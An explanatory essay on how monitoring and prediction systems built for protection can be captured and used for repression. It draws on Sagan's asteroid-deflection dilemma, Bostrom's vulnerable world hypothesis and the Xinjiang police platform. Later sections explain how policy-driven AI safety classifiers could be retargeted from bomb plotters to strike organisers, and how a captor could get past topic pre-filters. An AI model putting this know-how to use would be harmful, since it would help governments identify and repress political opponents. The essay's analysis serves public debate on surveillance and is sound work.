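# How monitoring and prediction systems built for protection can be captured and turned to repression

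## What protective monitoring is and what it means to capture it

Protective monitoring means collecting and analyzing data about people or things to prevent serious harm. Banks screen payments for money laundering, border agencies check passenger lists against the names of terrorism suspects, health authorities test sewage for viruses, and companies that run AI chatbots scan conversations for users who want help with weapons. Much of this work relies on prediction, because to act before harm occurs, operators must estimate who is likely to cause it.

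A system that a government builds to find a few dangerous people in a large population can also be used to find other people, and that ability passes to whoever controls the system later. Critics argue that this makes large monitoring systems attractive targets for foreign intruders, abusive officials and would-be dictators. They add that AI makes these systems more attractive, because software can now analyze messages and video that once required large teams of analysts.

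### Four stages, and one person's record

A hypothetical country wants to stop bombings. One of its residents, Dana Orlov, works nights at a rail depot and grows potatoes on a rented plot.

The first stage is collection. In March Dana buys forty kilograms of ammonium nitrate fertiliser, and the law requires the shop to report the sale. Her phone company stores the location of her phone, which is beside the railway most nights. A camera on a bus stores an image of her face. The three records are still held separately under different identifiers (a loyalty-card number, a SIM number and a picture), and an analyst could learn little from any one of them.

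Next, software links the records to a person. The loyalty card has a phone number attached, the phone contract includes a national identity number, and the identity register holds a photograph that matches the bus image. An official who opens the resulting file on Dana Orlov can see more about her than the shop, the phone company or the bus operator knew. Identification mistakes tend to happen at this stage. If the software confuses Dana with a cousin of the same name, every later step will be about the wrong woman.

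The third stage is inference. A statistical model trained on past bombing cases compares Dana's file with those of convicted people and produces a prediction score, a number or flag that expresses how likely a person is to do something. Dana's score is 0.83 because bulk fertiliser and long nights near a railway resemble the pattern in the old cases, but the score contains no information about the potatoes.

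The last step is the response. The police have set a threshold of 0.8, so an officer receives Dana's name, visits her, looks at the plot and the depot's rota, and closes the file. Other systems respond automatically, as when a bank's software freezes an account or a border gate stays shut.

It helps to distinguish the stages because different bodies can run them, and a safeguard at one stage may do nothing at another. A rule that the phone company must delete location data after thirty days limits how much of Dana's location history anyone can collect, but it does not affect a score that the model computed on day twenty-nine.

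### Concentration and capture

Concentration is the degree to which one person or body can operate the whole monitoring system without anyone else's consent. Suppose the phone company releases locations only on a judge's order, a separate registry links the data, and a third agency runs the model. A minister who wants a file on a rival then has to persuade or deceive several institutions. If a single ministry runs all four stages behind one administrator's password, the minister needs only one compliant employee. Concentration doesn't depend on size, so a small system in a single police station can be more concentrated than a nationwide one.

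A monitoring system is captured when effective control of it passes to people its safeguards exist to exclude, or when it is turned to a purpose they exist to prevent. Either can happen without the other. A foreign intelligence service may gain control of the searches while the ministry still owns the building and pays the staff. Or the same officials may stay in charge but retrain the model on people who attended banned meetings, so that someone who once went to a union rally gets a new score from old records.

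There are four main ways to capture a protective monitoring system. An invading army or a new regime can seize the territory and, with it, the system's files, machines and often its staff. Intruders can break in and use the system while its owner still believes it is secure. An insider with a legitimate login can run searches for private ends or for a paying client. The lawful owner can also repurpose the system by statute, by secret order or through function creep, the gradual extension of a system to uses beyond the one that justified its approval.

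Function creep, the last route, is the hardest to judge because it becomes capture only when it reaches uses that the safeguards exist to exclude, and people will disagree about where that point lies. Few would call it capture if a parliament openly voted to let police use the bombing system in murder cases, even though the vote would change the system's purpose. A ministry that uses the system on opposition candidates has clearly captured it.

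Some bad outcomes are not capture. Honest error, for example, can occur on a large scale while the intended operators pursue the intended aim. Suppose the country has ten million adults, of whom 100 are planning a bombing. If the model flags 99 of those 100 and wrongly flags one per cent of everyone else, it will flag about 100,000 innocent people, and only about one flagged person in a thousand will be a bomber. That may be reason enough not to build the system, even without capture.

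A plain data leak also differs from capture. A thief who copies Dana's file and sells it has harmed her, but cannot run a new search on her tomorrow. If the thief takes the whole linked register, however, the leak amounts to capture in most of the ways that matter, because a buyer with their own software could then carry out the inference and the response without the original system.

Secret police design some monitoring systems from the start to find dissidents. These systems have not been captured, because their control and purpose are what the designers intended. They are good evidence of what monitoring can do to an opposition, but not of how often protective systems go wrong. Counting them as captures would inflate any estimate of that risk.

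### The asteroid deflection dilemma

The worry that a protective capability might make people less safe overall has a well-known precedent in planetary science. In *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions* (1994), Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro asked whether governments should prepare to push asteroids off a collision course with Earth. The most widely discussed method was a series of nuclear explosions near the asteroid's surface, each of which would shift its orbit slightly. Sagan and Ostro objected that anyone who can push a dangerous asteroid away can also push a harmless one towards Earth, which they granted is harder, but not by orders of magnitude.

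Their case depends on two probabilities. An impact large enough to wreck global civilisation happens roughly once in 500,000 years, so the chance of one in a given century is about 1 in 5,000. Deflection technology that works perfectly as a defence removes this risk, but adds the risk that somebody uses it to cause such an impact. It therefore makes the world safer only if the chance of misuse is below about 1 in 5,000 per century, which is a demanding standard. Sagan and Ostro called the probability of misuse unknown "but probably much higher", and pointed to Hitler's order in 1945 to destroy Germany's own means of survival as evidence that people who would do such a thing sometimes reach the top of industrial states.

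Sagan and Ostro also considered how often a misuser would have the opportunity. Of the 100 or so large Earth-crossing asteroids then known, about one a century would pass close enough for someone to steer it into the Earth. But the full population was probably about 2,000, and a complete catalogue would let an attacker find a suitable object within a few years. They did not calculate a ratio, but 2,000 objects would give about twenty opportunities a century, compared with a 1-in-5,000 chance of a natural catastrophe in the same period. That is roughly 100,000 opportunities for misuse each time the defence is needed. This figure is accurate to an order of magnitude at best, because the asteroid count starts at a diameter of one kilometre and the threshold for global catastrophe was nearer one and a half. The ratio does not measure how often anyone would attempt misuse, but taking up about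 one opportunity in 100,000 would be enough to cancel the whole benefit of the defence.

Sagan and Ostro supported Spaceguard, a proposed telescope survey that would find more than 95 per cent of the threatening objects within 30 years for $300 million. They did so even though its catalogue would also shorten an attacker's wait for a suitable asteroid. In the terms used above, they accepted collection, linking and prediction, and wanted to hold back only the response. The response could wait because a survey would normally reveal a dangerous asteroid decades before impact, leaving time to build a defence. Morrison, in *Carl Sagan & Edward Teller*, recalls that Sagan saw no way out of the dilemma except to defer asteroid defence until people might handle it more responsibly. But Teller, a physicist and advocate of nuclear weapons, wanted to test nuclear defences.

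Sagan and Ostro doubted that any ownership arrangement would solve the problem. Given the politics of 1994, they thought it wildly unrealistic to spread asteroid-deflection technology among many nations so that each could check the others, or to confine it to the United Nations. Open Forum's *Planet wars* later proposed a consortium of leading states with sole legal authority over asteroid mapping and diversion. This would make control less concentrated if every member had to consent to a launch, but if the consortium had a single commander, seizing that command would be enough to capture the system.

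Thirty years after the original essay, *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons*, a research note from Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, argued that Sagan had overstated the danger because an asteroid would make a poor weapon. It destroys friend and foe alike, the attacker can use it only once, and a suitable one may not be nearby when a war begins. The note cites an analysis from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, which found that even at best an attack would take months from the decision to the impact. In that time the defender could see the asteroid coming and push it away again. Deflecting it would also be easier than aiming it, because any course that misses the Earth will do. Founders Pledge expects people who want to kill everyone to choose something cheaper, such as a contagious biological weapon.

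Most of this is persuasive, but it has some weaknesses. The defender has to notice that an asteroid has changed course, and Nautilus' *Should We Really Be Messing with Asteroid Orbits?* points out that existing surveys concentrate on finding new objects and do not routinely recheck the roughly 30,000 already catalogued. The technology has also advanced since 1994. In 2022 NASA's DART spacecraft struck the small asteroid Dimorphos and shortened its twelve-hour orbit around a larger companion by 32 minutes. Founders Pledge regards its claim that militaries do not seek maximum damage as probably its weakest, because the Soviet Union worked on biological weapons of doubtful military use. A longer version of the note, *Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection*, also considers a case much closer to capture, in which a terrorist group or rogue state hijacks the controls of someone else's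 deflection mission. It finds the danger limited, because a system that can push an asteroid off one path cannot necessarily steer it onto a target as small as the Earth.

The reply seems to succeed against asteroid weapons because it shows that *m* is small, but it doesn't undermine the comparison between *m* and *n* as a way of thinking about protective technology. Its reasons for a small *m* are mostly facts about asteroids, and few of them apply to monitoring. A monitoring system can single out one person, and its operator can search it in seconds, every day, often without the target's knowledge. Targeting is also no harder for a captor than for a protector, because finding a union organiser in the files is much the same task as finding a bomber.

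The comparison is less favourable to critics of monitoring in another respect. Sagan could recommend waiting because it carried almost no risk. Bombings and epidemics seldom come with decades of warning, so a government that waits until a threat is visible before building a monitoring system may be too late. Sagan and Ostro faced a similar problem with long-period comets, which might be detected only a few months before impact. They judged that a defence against these comets was beyond the world's means and would bring even less acceptable risks than the others. The benefits of monitoring have to be argued for, because nobody can read them off a table of impact rates.

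### The argument in five premises

Applied to monitoring, the argument runs as follows.

1. There are real reasons to build such systems. Some harms are so severe, and arrive so quickly, that finding them in advance is worth a great deal; the philosopher Nick Bostrom has even described a worldwide "high-tech panopticon" as a possible defence against technologies that would let small groups devastate civilisation.
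2. The capability transfers from protection to repression. The stages that found Dana Orlov the gardener can find Dana Orlov the union member.
3. Control does change hands, by one or another of the four routes, often enough that a builder has to plan for it.
4. Captured monitoring helps rulers stay in power. Capture could then cost far more than an episode of abuse, and at the extreme could contribute to lock-in, a state of affairs that, once reached, is very unlikely to be reversed for a very long time.
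5. Safeguards may fail when people need them, because by then the captor may command the judges, auditors and engineers who operate them.

Building the system can therefore add more danger than it removes, though this may differ from one system to the next. A sewage-testing programme that stores no names is of very little use to a dictator. A national register that links phones, faces and payments is so useful to one that it would have to prevent a great deal of harm to be worth building.

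## The case for building powerful monitoring, and the warning that comes with it

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), argues that some harms could justify monitoring everyone. He concludes that if somebody invented a weapon of mass destruction that almost anyone could make, only states able to watch their whole populations could prevent disaster. He also warns that such states would have built much of the machinery that a totalitarian ruler needs.

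### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are moderately harmful ones or mixed blessings, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom puts down to luck rather than care. No one can put a ball back, because people cannot un-invent things.

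Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of nuclear weapons. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction. Turning it into a bomb took several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom imagines that a bomb had needed only a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. Szilard would want to keep this secret, but to persuade other physicists to stop publishing he would have to tell them why. If the American government closed the physics departments, the dismissed students would start guessing at the reason, and scientists abroad would make the discovery anyway. Many cities would be destroyed before governments banned glass and batteries. In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, the authorities keep order with paid informers, police raids on homes and on-the-spot executions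 for possessing banned materials.

Physics offers less reassurance than one might hope that highly destructive weapons will always be expensive. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) calculates that the energy in a one-kilotonne explosion would cost about $50,000 at wholesale electricity prices. Bombs are expensive because the material is scarce, an obstacle nobody could have known about before they understood nuclear physics.

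Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, which is the present one, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing even the most widely condemned crimes, no authority can reliably solve global coordination problems, and people act from a great variety of motives. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to feel at all confident that it is false.

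### Why deterrence is not enough

Most people would never destroy a city, and fear of punishment would stop many of the rest. Bostrom calls those who remain the "apocalyptic residual". They would act to destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. He finds it plausible that they make up more than one person in a million. In a world of 7.7 billion, that is more than 7,700 people, and civilisation could not survive if each of them destroyed a city.

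He considers gentler remedies too weak. Halting technological research everywhere would itself be a catastrophe, because it would mean permanent stagnation. Controlling materials works for enriched uranium, but not for weapons made from ingredients found in every kitchen. He estimates that changing people's motives enough to halve the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk from such weapons by only 5 or 10 per cent.

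That figure is surprisingly low because it is uncertain how destructive a new weapon would be, and therefore how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. Bostrom spreads this uncertainty evenly over orders of magnitude, so that needing one to ten attackers is as likely as needing ten to a hundred, or a hundred to a thousand. The 7,700 willing attackers would be enough for about 3.9 of these tenfold bands. Halving their number to 3,850 removes only 0.3 of a band, or about 8 per cent of the risk.

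That leaves preventive policing, which would require a state to watch its citizens closely enough to intercept anyone who began preparing an act of mass destruction. This conclusion applies mainly to weapons that individuals or small groups can use. Bostrom looks mainly to stronger global governance to deal with technologies that would tempt states to strike first, and with gradual harms, such as greenhouse gas emissions, that millions of people cause together. He concedes that states' greater control at home may have made past wars between them worse.

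### The High-tech Panopticon

To show what such policing might look like, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that point in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI software classifies the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects. If the software detects something suspicious, it sends the feed to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may remove the tag only in places that have enough sensors of their own. Bostrom chose the Orwellian name to remind readers of the other ways someone could use the system.

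The design includes privacy protections. Software blurs intimate parts of the body, and the system can withhold faces and name tags until an investigation needs them. Other software and human supervisors check the officers for abuse. In one variant, a hundred randomly chosen citizens watch an anonymised clip, and the authorities receive the full version only if at least ten of them think it deserves attention. These measures would give Dana Orlov some protection from a prying officer, but much less from a government that had captured the whole system, because investigators must be able to recover the hidden faces, and whoever runs the software can change what it hides.

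Bostrom thinks that falling prices for cameras, storage and computing may soon make the system affordable. He writes that if a year's monitoring cost about $140 a person, covering everyone on Earth would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP. That is true if GDP is measured at purchasing power parity, but not at market exchange rates. Monitoring the roughly 7.7 billion people alive in 2019 would have cost about $1.08 trillion. World GDP that year was about $88 trillion at market exchange rates, so the share would have been 1.2 per cent. At purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries, world GDP was at least $130 trillion and the share about 0.8 per cent. By 2025 growth and inflation had brought the market-rate share down to about 1 per cent, assuming the same $140.

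The $140 is hypothetical, and Bostrom does not claim that anyone could supply the system at that price today. Even if the whole sum went on officers who cost $10 an hour, it would pay for only 14 of the 8,760 hours in a wearer's year, so software would have to do nearly all the watching. According to *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), AI has sharply reduced the cost and labour of large-scale surveillance. That supports Bostrom's expectation about prices, but regimes that want to watch their opponents can make the same savings.

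### Building early and waiting

Bostrom thinks that waiting until a black ball appears could leave too little time to respond. Waiting was reasonable in Sagan's asteroid case, but a dangerous invention might give almost no warning. A laboratory could publish a paper, a blogger could explain how anyone could use the result to cause mass destruction, and governments would have only days or even hours to act. Building the Panopticon and winning political support for it would take years. Bostrom also doubts that a visible danger is enough to produce a quick response, because both superpowers accepted that the nuclear threat was real, yet decades of effort brought only limited disarmament.

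He therefore considers building the system in advance and holding most of its powers in reserve. As a counterargument, he quotes a 2013 passage by Julian Sanchez, a writer on privacy. Sanchez imagines a law that puts cameras in every home and lets officials switch them on only with a warrant. Officials might follow the law scrupulously for many years. But the cameras would be hard to remove, and Sanchez thinks they would prove "too potent a tool of control" if they ever passed to people who wanted to use them against the public, whether from panic, malice or misplaced confidence in their own judgement.

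Bostrom accepts this danger. He calls the result turnkey totalitarianism, meaning that the machinery for total control already exists and needs only someone willing to use it, and he says that building it is risky even if nobody intends to use it that way. The standby plan makes this risk hard to avoid, because a system that can protect people from a sudden threat must start within hours, and it would start just as quickly for the leader of a coup. A dictator who had to build it from nothing would need years, which would give opponents time to organise. Standby also protects people less, since a system that is switched off cannot detect the first person to misuse a discovery that nobody else has noticed.

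Bostrom describes the proposal in detail but does not say that governments should adopt it. He claims to have found a *pro tanto* reason for stronger surveillance, meaning one that counts in its favour but that other reasons may outweigh, and he offers no judgement on the overall balance. He adds that the reason carries more weight the likelier his hypothesis is, so that halving the hypothesis's probability would roughly halve the weight. According to Futurism's *Big Brother*, he told the audience at a TED conference that mass surveillance and global governance had "huge downsides and indeed massive risks". *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a critical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, acknowledges that his claim is limited but still describes the Panopticon as Bostrom's plan and as a supposed one-size-fits-all antidote. A commenter on the essay objected, with some justification,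 that this misrepresents Bostrom.

### Can safeguards be designed in?

One of Bostrom's three replies to the danger of turnkey totalitarianism is that engineers and lawmakers could build in safeguards. Several independent bodies might have to consent before the system could operate, and each official might see only the information a particular decision requires, an approach he calls structured transparency. He thinks the result could be highly effective at its official job but only "somewhat resistant" to other uses. He leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve this, and adds in a note that people might subvert a well-intentioned project while carrying it out, or discover its flaws only after it had run normally for a while.

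*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* raises a more basic objection. A worldwide surveillance state would be a single point of failure for civilisation, and every ambitious group would try to control it, including those with no interest in preventing catastrophes. Even loyal rulers would have to stay in power to do their job, which would give them a motive to crush dissent and block inventions that might strengthen their rivals. The essay supports this with the history of mass killing by states, including by the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia. That history shows how much harm a government can do to its own people, but it is weaker evidence about monitoring, because the Khmer Rouge killed without anything resembling the Panopticon.

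Bostrom shares part of this worry. He writes that if a pernicious ideology or a special interest captured a world government, it could be "game over for political progress". Capture would be less disastrous if each country ran its own monitoring system, but gaps in coverage would be more likely. If one person anywhere could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single country that declined to monitor its citizens would leave everyone else exposed. Bostrom says that other states would then have grounds for complaint.

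Nielsen is more hopeful about design. He regards the Panopticon as an extreme solution, but asks whether people could develop "provably beneficial surveillance", with very strong guarantees that it would preserve liberty while suppressing catastrophic risks. He notes that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, the East German secret police, knew about the typical citizen. Yet technology companies and America's National Security Agency seem to him to have done surprisingly little harm to individuals. He also expects easy improvements, because most surveillance systems have had little outside oversight. But he does not offer a design, and the present owners' restraint is poor evidence of how someone who captured these systems would use the same data.

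The standby plan also complicates safeguards. Requiring more bodies to consent makes the system harder to capture, but it may delay a response when there are only hours to spare. An emergency override would solve the delay, but it would be the first thing a captor would want to control.

### Would a calm project prevent a worse one?

Bostrom also argues that a careful project, begun in a period of relative calm, might reduce the risk of totalitarianism by forestalling a more dangerous project that governments would otherwise start during a crisis. For example, he expects that if easily made nuclear weapons had destroyed a few cities, the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) similarly warns that governments that feared bioterrorism or uncontrolled AI might turn to intense surveillance, which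 could prepare the way for an entrenched totalitarian regime.

Building a monitoring system carefully before a crisis lowers the risk of capture only if a crisis is likely enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system built carefully now has a 5 per cent chance of being captured and one rushed out in a crisis has a 20 per cent chance. Without the early project, the rushed system will be built only if a crisis comes. If the chance of a crisis is 10 per cent, waiting carries a 2 per cent risk of capture, less than half the risk of building now. With these numbers, building now is safer only if the chance of a crisis is above 25 per cent.

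Even that assumes the careful system would keep its safeguards when the crisis came. A frightened parliament could vote to remove them, and it would then have a finished system instead of a plan for one. Bostrom mentions that the early project could also backfire by inspiring other governments to build versions without the same democratic safeguards, even if the original worked exactly as its designers intended.

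### Is the protection worth the risk?

Bostrom's remaining reply is that even if the project made totalitarianism more likely, the protection might be worth that risk. Whether it is depends on how much protection the system would provide, and critics have questioned this in several ways.

Some doubt that many people want to cause mass destruction. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, an anonymous forum post presented as tentative thoughts, concludes that worldwide surveillance is probably a bad idea, partly because it could make permanent totalitarianism more likely. It argues that terrorists usually see destruction as a means to some other goal, so governments may be able to negotiate with them. People who want a catastrophe for its own sake are much rarer and probably less competent. But Bostrom can point to Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which both sought nuclear and biological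 weapons. And if Bostrom is right to spread his uncertainty over orders of magnitude, having 770 willing attackers instead of 7,700 would reduce the risk by only about a quarter. The risk would disappear only if almost nobody were both willing and able.

Surveillance might also produce new attackers. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković, an astronomer who writes on global risks, describes a vicious circle in which stronger monitoring leads to creeping totalitarianism, which radicalises more people and leaves civilisation more vulnerable than before. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humanity, and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. The novel illustrates how the process might work but not how common it is, which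 Ćirković does not measure, though he calls for more research. He also thinks that some critics have misread Bostrom, whose proposed measures become more severe only as the threat grows. Ćirković accepts that something like the Panopticon could be necessary in an unlucky world.

How much radicalisation matters depends on how the risk grows with the number of attackers. On Bostrom's assumption, doubling the number of attackers from 7,700 would raise the risk by about 8 per cent, a small loss for a system that halved the risk. But if each new attacker added the same small chance of disaster, doubling the number of attackers would cancel the system's benefit.

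There may also be less intrusive ways to deal with a black ball. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* suggests that cheap and effective vaccines, better protective equipment or improvements to the human immune system could defeat an engineered disease. It argues that faster progress on many fronts would make such antidotes more likely to arrive in time. This assumes that every dangerous technology has an antidote, and it depends on luck in the order in which the two appear. To rely less on luck, Ćirković proposes mapping possible technologies in advance, so that researchers can recognise black balls before anyone invents them.

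### One risk against another

Monitoring is worth the risk only if it prevents more expected harm than it adds. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance this century of a catastrophe that monitoring could prevent, and the system would cut that chance to 1 per cent. If lasting tyranny would be exactly as bad as the catastrophe, the benefit disappears once the system raises the risk of tyranny by 1 percentage point. If tyranny would be twice as bad, an increase of half a point is enough.

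| How bad lasting tyranny would be, compared with the catastrophe | Added risk of tyranny that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|
| One-tenth as bad | 10 percentage points |
| Half as bad | 2 percentage points |
| Equally bad | 1 percentage point |
| Twice as bad | 0.5 percentage points |
| Ten times as bad | 0.1 percentage points |

People could reasonably choose very different rows. Someone concerned with human extinction may prefer the top of the table, because people living under tyranny are still alive and their descendants might overthrow it. But Bostrom sets his threshold for devastation far below extinction, and a civilisation that lost 15 per cent of its people could recover. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) classes a stable surveillance regime as an existential catastrophe under the philosopher Toby Ord's definition, which covers the permanent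 loss of humanity's potential as well as extinction. Anyone who agrees may think lasting tyranny is ten times worse than a disaster from which people recover, in which case an added risk of one in a thousand would be too much.

Even so, monitoring has more room for error than asteroid deflection did. If the two harms are equally bad, the 1 percentage point in this example is fifty times the risk of misuse that would cancel the benefit of asteroid defence. The added risk of tyranny is much harder to estimate than the rate of asteroid impacts. The economist Bryan Caplan is one of the few people to have estimated the risk of lasting world totalitarianism, but his figure does not show how much a particular monitoring system would add to it.

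The calculation also omits effects that do not depend on capture. Bostrom expects that the Panopticon would greatly reduce ordinary crime and might help strangers trust one another. He also thinks people who felt they were always being recorded could become guarded and conventional.

The benefit should include only what the system adds to more limited measures. Bostrom suggests that it may be prudent to start with such measures, including tracking important biological materials, running background checks on laboratory staff, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that fewer people need their own machines. If these steps had already reduced the risk from 2 per cent to 1.2 per cent, a system that halved the remaining risk would avert 0.6 percentage points instead of 1, and every figure in the right-hand column would fall by 40 per cent. Bostrom cautions that limited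 measures cover only some of the possible black balls, and perhaps only for a while. But limited measures would also be much less useful to anyone who captured them, because a list of DNA orders, for example, reveals little about the political opposition.

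## Why a system that can protect can also repress

Some monitoring systems would be far more useful than others to someone who captured them, mainly because more of the system would still work if that person changed its target.

### General parts and specific parts

In the hypothetical country that wants to stop bombings, most of what the government has built could also be used to find other people. The rule that shops must report fertiliser sales is specific to explosives, so a ministry looking for union members would learn little from it. But Dana Orlov's phone company records where she sleeps, works and meets people, and those records would help with either search. Linking is the most general stage, because an identity number that connects a loyalty card to a phone contract will also connect a petition or a donation to the same file.

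Only part of the inference step can be reused for repression without change. The same training software can produce a model to find almost any group, but it needs labels, meaning past cases marked as examples of that group. Dana's score came from a model trained on the files of convicted bombers. That model would be poor at finding union organisers, because it relies on signs such as purchases of ammonium nitrate, which organisers don't usually buy. A ministry that wanted to find organisers would need examples of them, which it could take from old arrest records or a seized membership list.

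The alert threshold is also specific, but it is only a number, so an official could lower it from 0.8 to 0.5 and bring many more people under suspicion without changing anything else. At the response stage, police officers, border gates and account freezes can be used against anyone on the list.

The parts that tie a system to its purpose are mostly small and easy to replace, while the general parts can take years to build. Russia's experience shows how hard building those general parts can be. The Insider's *AI in an iron grip*, an article on how dictatorships use AI, reports that by May 2026 only about 7 per cent of Russia's 15 million video cameras were connected to AI software. The FSB, the Russian security service, also hired a company to build a system that would combine news reports with the service's own files, identify opposition figures and forecast protests. The developers could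 not produce a stable version that joined the open and secret parts. Someone who captured a working protective system would get data that had already been combined.

Repression often doesn't need the inference stage. An official who wants to know who attended a banned meeting can search for every phone that was near the hall that evening, without using labels or predictions. A law that banned prediction scores but left the linked records in place would therefore do very little for Dana the union member, though it would help in the case where Dana is a gardener whom the model wrongly suspected.

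### What language models change

Monitoring what people write on a large scale used to require many readers. Suppose each of the ten million adults in Dana's country writes 500 words of messages a day. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000 words, so the ministry would need about 42,000 readers. At $50 a day each, they would cost about $2.1 million a day. If software could read a million words for a dollar, the same work would cost $5,000 a day. The software price is an assumption, but it would have to be about 400 times higher before the readers became cheaper.

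Keyword filters were always cheap, but people could get round them. Chinese internet users wrote "river crab", which in Chinese sounds like "harmonisation", a euphemism for censorship. Only a human moderator would catch the pun. According to The Insider, newer models can follow context and sarcasm, read upside-down text in images and transcribe voice messages, so China now needs people mainly to supervise the software and decide the hardest political cases.

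Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) are more cautious in *The party's AI*, a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. They agree that AI does much of the online censorship in China, but they reviewed more than 100 job advertisements for content censors and found that companies still depend on people for cultural and political judgement. The advertisements do not show how many fewer censors companies need than before.

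Language also limits monitoring. Ryan and colleagues found that DeepSeek and most other commercial models cannot monitor Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian or Korean effectively, because companies have little reason to build expensive models for such small markets. The Chinese state is therefore paying for models in these languages, explicitly to monitor and control what their speakers write and say. So general-purpose models may not work well on the people a government most wants to watch, but a determined government can pay for models that do.

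Language models also make it easier to change what a system looks for. A traditional classifier, a program that sorts text into categories such as safe and unsafe, learns from thousands of examples that people have labelled. If its owner wants a new category, engineers have to collect new examples and retrain it. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two models that instead take a written policy from the owner along with the text to be checked. The model reasons about whether the text falls under the policy and returns a verdict, so the owner can change the target by editing the policy.

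OpenAI released these models to help companies moderate content, and one of its examples is a gaming forum that wants to find posts about cheating. The same method would let a ministry replace "people seeking materials for a bomb" with "people organising a strike". The ministry would not need labelled strike messages or engineers to train a model on them. Those engineers might have refused or told a journalist. Anyone may download and modify the models. The smaller one fits on a graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory, according to the technology news site TechInformed, so a government could run it on its own machines, where OpenAI could not switch it off.

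OpenAI found that the method can be less accurate than a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples, and that its reasoning takes too much time and computing power to run easily on everything people post. For subjects such as biology, OpenAI first uses small, fast classifiers to pick out relevant conversations, then applies the slower model to those. This would hinder anyone who captured such a system, because a filter trained to detect biology would not pass on messages about strikes. But they could select by person instead, and run the slower model on everything that 5,000 known activists wrote.

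Governments with stronger legal limits are adopting similar tools. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* concludes that British intelligence agencies probably use AI to map relationships, predict movements and identify targets in bulk data. The campaign group had to infer much of this from leaked documents, procurement notices and public statements, so it has better evidence of what the agencies want from AI than of how well the tools work.

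### Why false alarms matter less to a repressive government

The bombing model in Dana's country caught 99 per cent of plotters and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of everyone else. In a country of 100 million people with 1,000 plotters, an equally accurate model would flag 990 plotters and 999,990 innocent people.

A flagged resident is still about 99 times as likely to be a plotter as a randomly chosen resident, whose chance is 1 in 100,000. But the police have to follow up each flag. If ruling out a plot takes 200 hours of work, a million investigations would occupy more than 110,000 full-time officers for a year. Nearly all the people they investigated would be innocent, and some of the plotters would probably attack before an officer reached their file.

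More detectors would help if their mistakes were unrelated. A second detector, equally accurate and applied only to the people the first one flagged, would leave 980 plotters and about 10,000 innocent people. A third would leave 970 plotters and about 100 innocent people, a list police could use. But detectors that draw on the same linked records tend to make the same mistakes. Dana's fertiliser and her nights beside the railway would count against her in the second detector for the same reason they did in the first.

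A government that doesn't mind punishing the innocent can skip the extra tests and detain everyone on the first list. It would lock up 1 per cent of the population, including 99 per cent of the plotters. If it also wanted to frighten the rest of the population, detaining innocent people might even help.

The share of flagged people who are real targets rises further if the government looks for political opponents instead of bombers, because opponents are much more common. For example, a banned party might have 5 million supporters, whom a detector could identify with the same accuracy.

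| | Bomb plotters | Supporters of the banned party |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the population | 1,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Correctly flagged | 990 | 4,950,000 |
| Wrongly flagged | 999,990 | 950,000 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 0.1 per cent | 84 per cent |

A detector that is nearly useless for precise prevention becomes a fairly reliable way to find opponents, with no improvement in the technology. In practice, its accuracy would differ between the two groups. Party supporters may be easier to find because they give money, attend meetings and write to one another, although some would learn to hide this if the party were banned.

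A weak system can also deter people who think it is strong. Steven Feldstein, who interviewed staff at public security agencies around the world, warns that the agencies often exaggerate what their systems can do (reported in Olvera, 2024, *How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere*). Exaggeration may keep someone from joining a protest, but it won't stop a bomber who is willing to die and whom the system has missed. Whether monitoring reduces protest is a separate empirical question.

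### Xinjiang's Integrated Joint Operations Platform

The clearest documented example of prediction used for repression is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a police system in Xinjiang, in north-west China. Its supplier is a subsidiary of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, a state-owned military contractor. In March 2016 the parent company announced that it had won a government contract for a program to predict terrorism from citizens' everyday behaviour. Violence in the region had included riots that killed nearly 200 people in 2009 and the bombing of a market in 2014. From late 2016 the authorities detained Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims en masse. Credible estimates put the number held in "political education" camps at up to one million, out of a Turkic Muslim population of 13 million.

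Much of what outsiders know about the platform comes from Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). The organisation obtained the mobile app that officials use to communicate with the platform, and the Berlin security company Cure53 reverse-engineered it. The researchers could see the app's instructions to officials on what to collect and investigate, but not how the central system generated its lists, because they did not log in or connect to the platform's servers.

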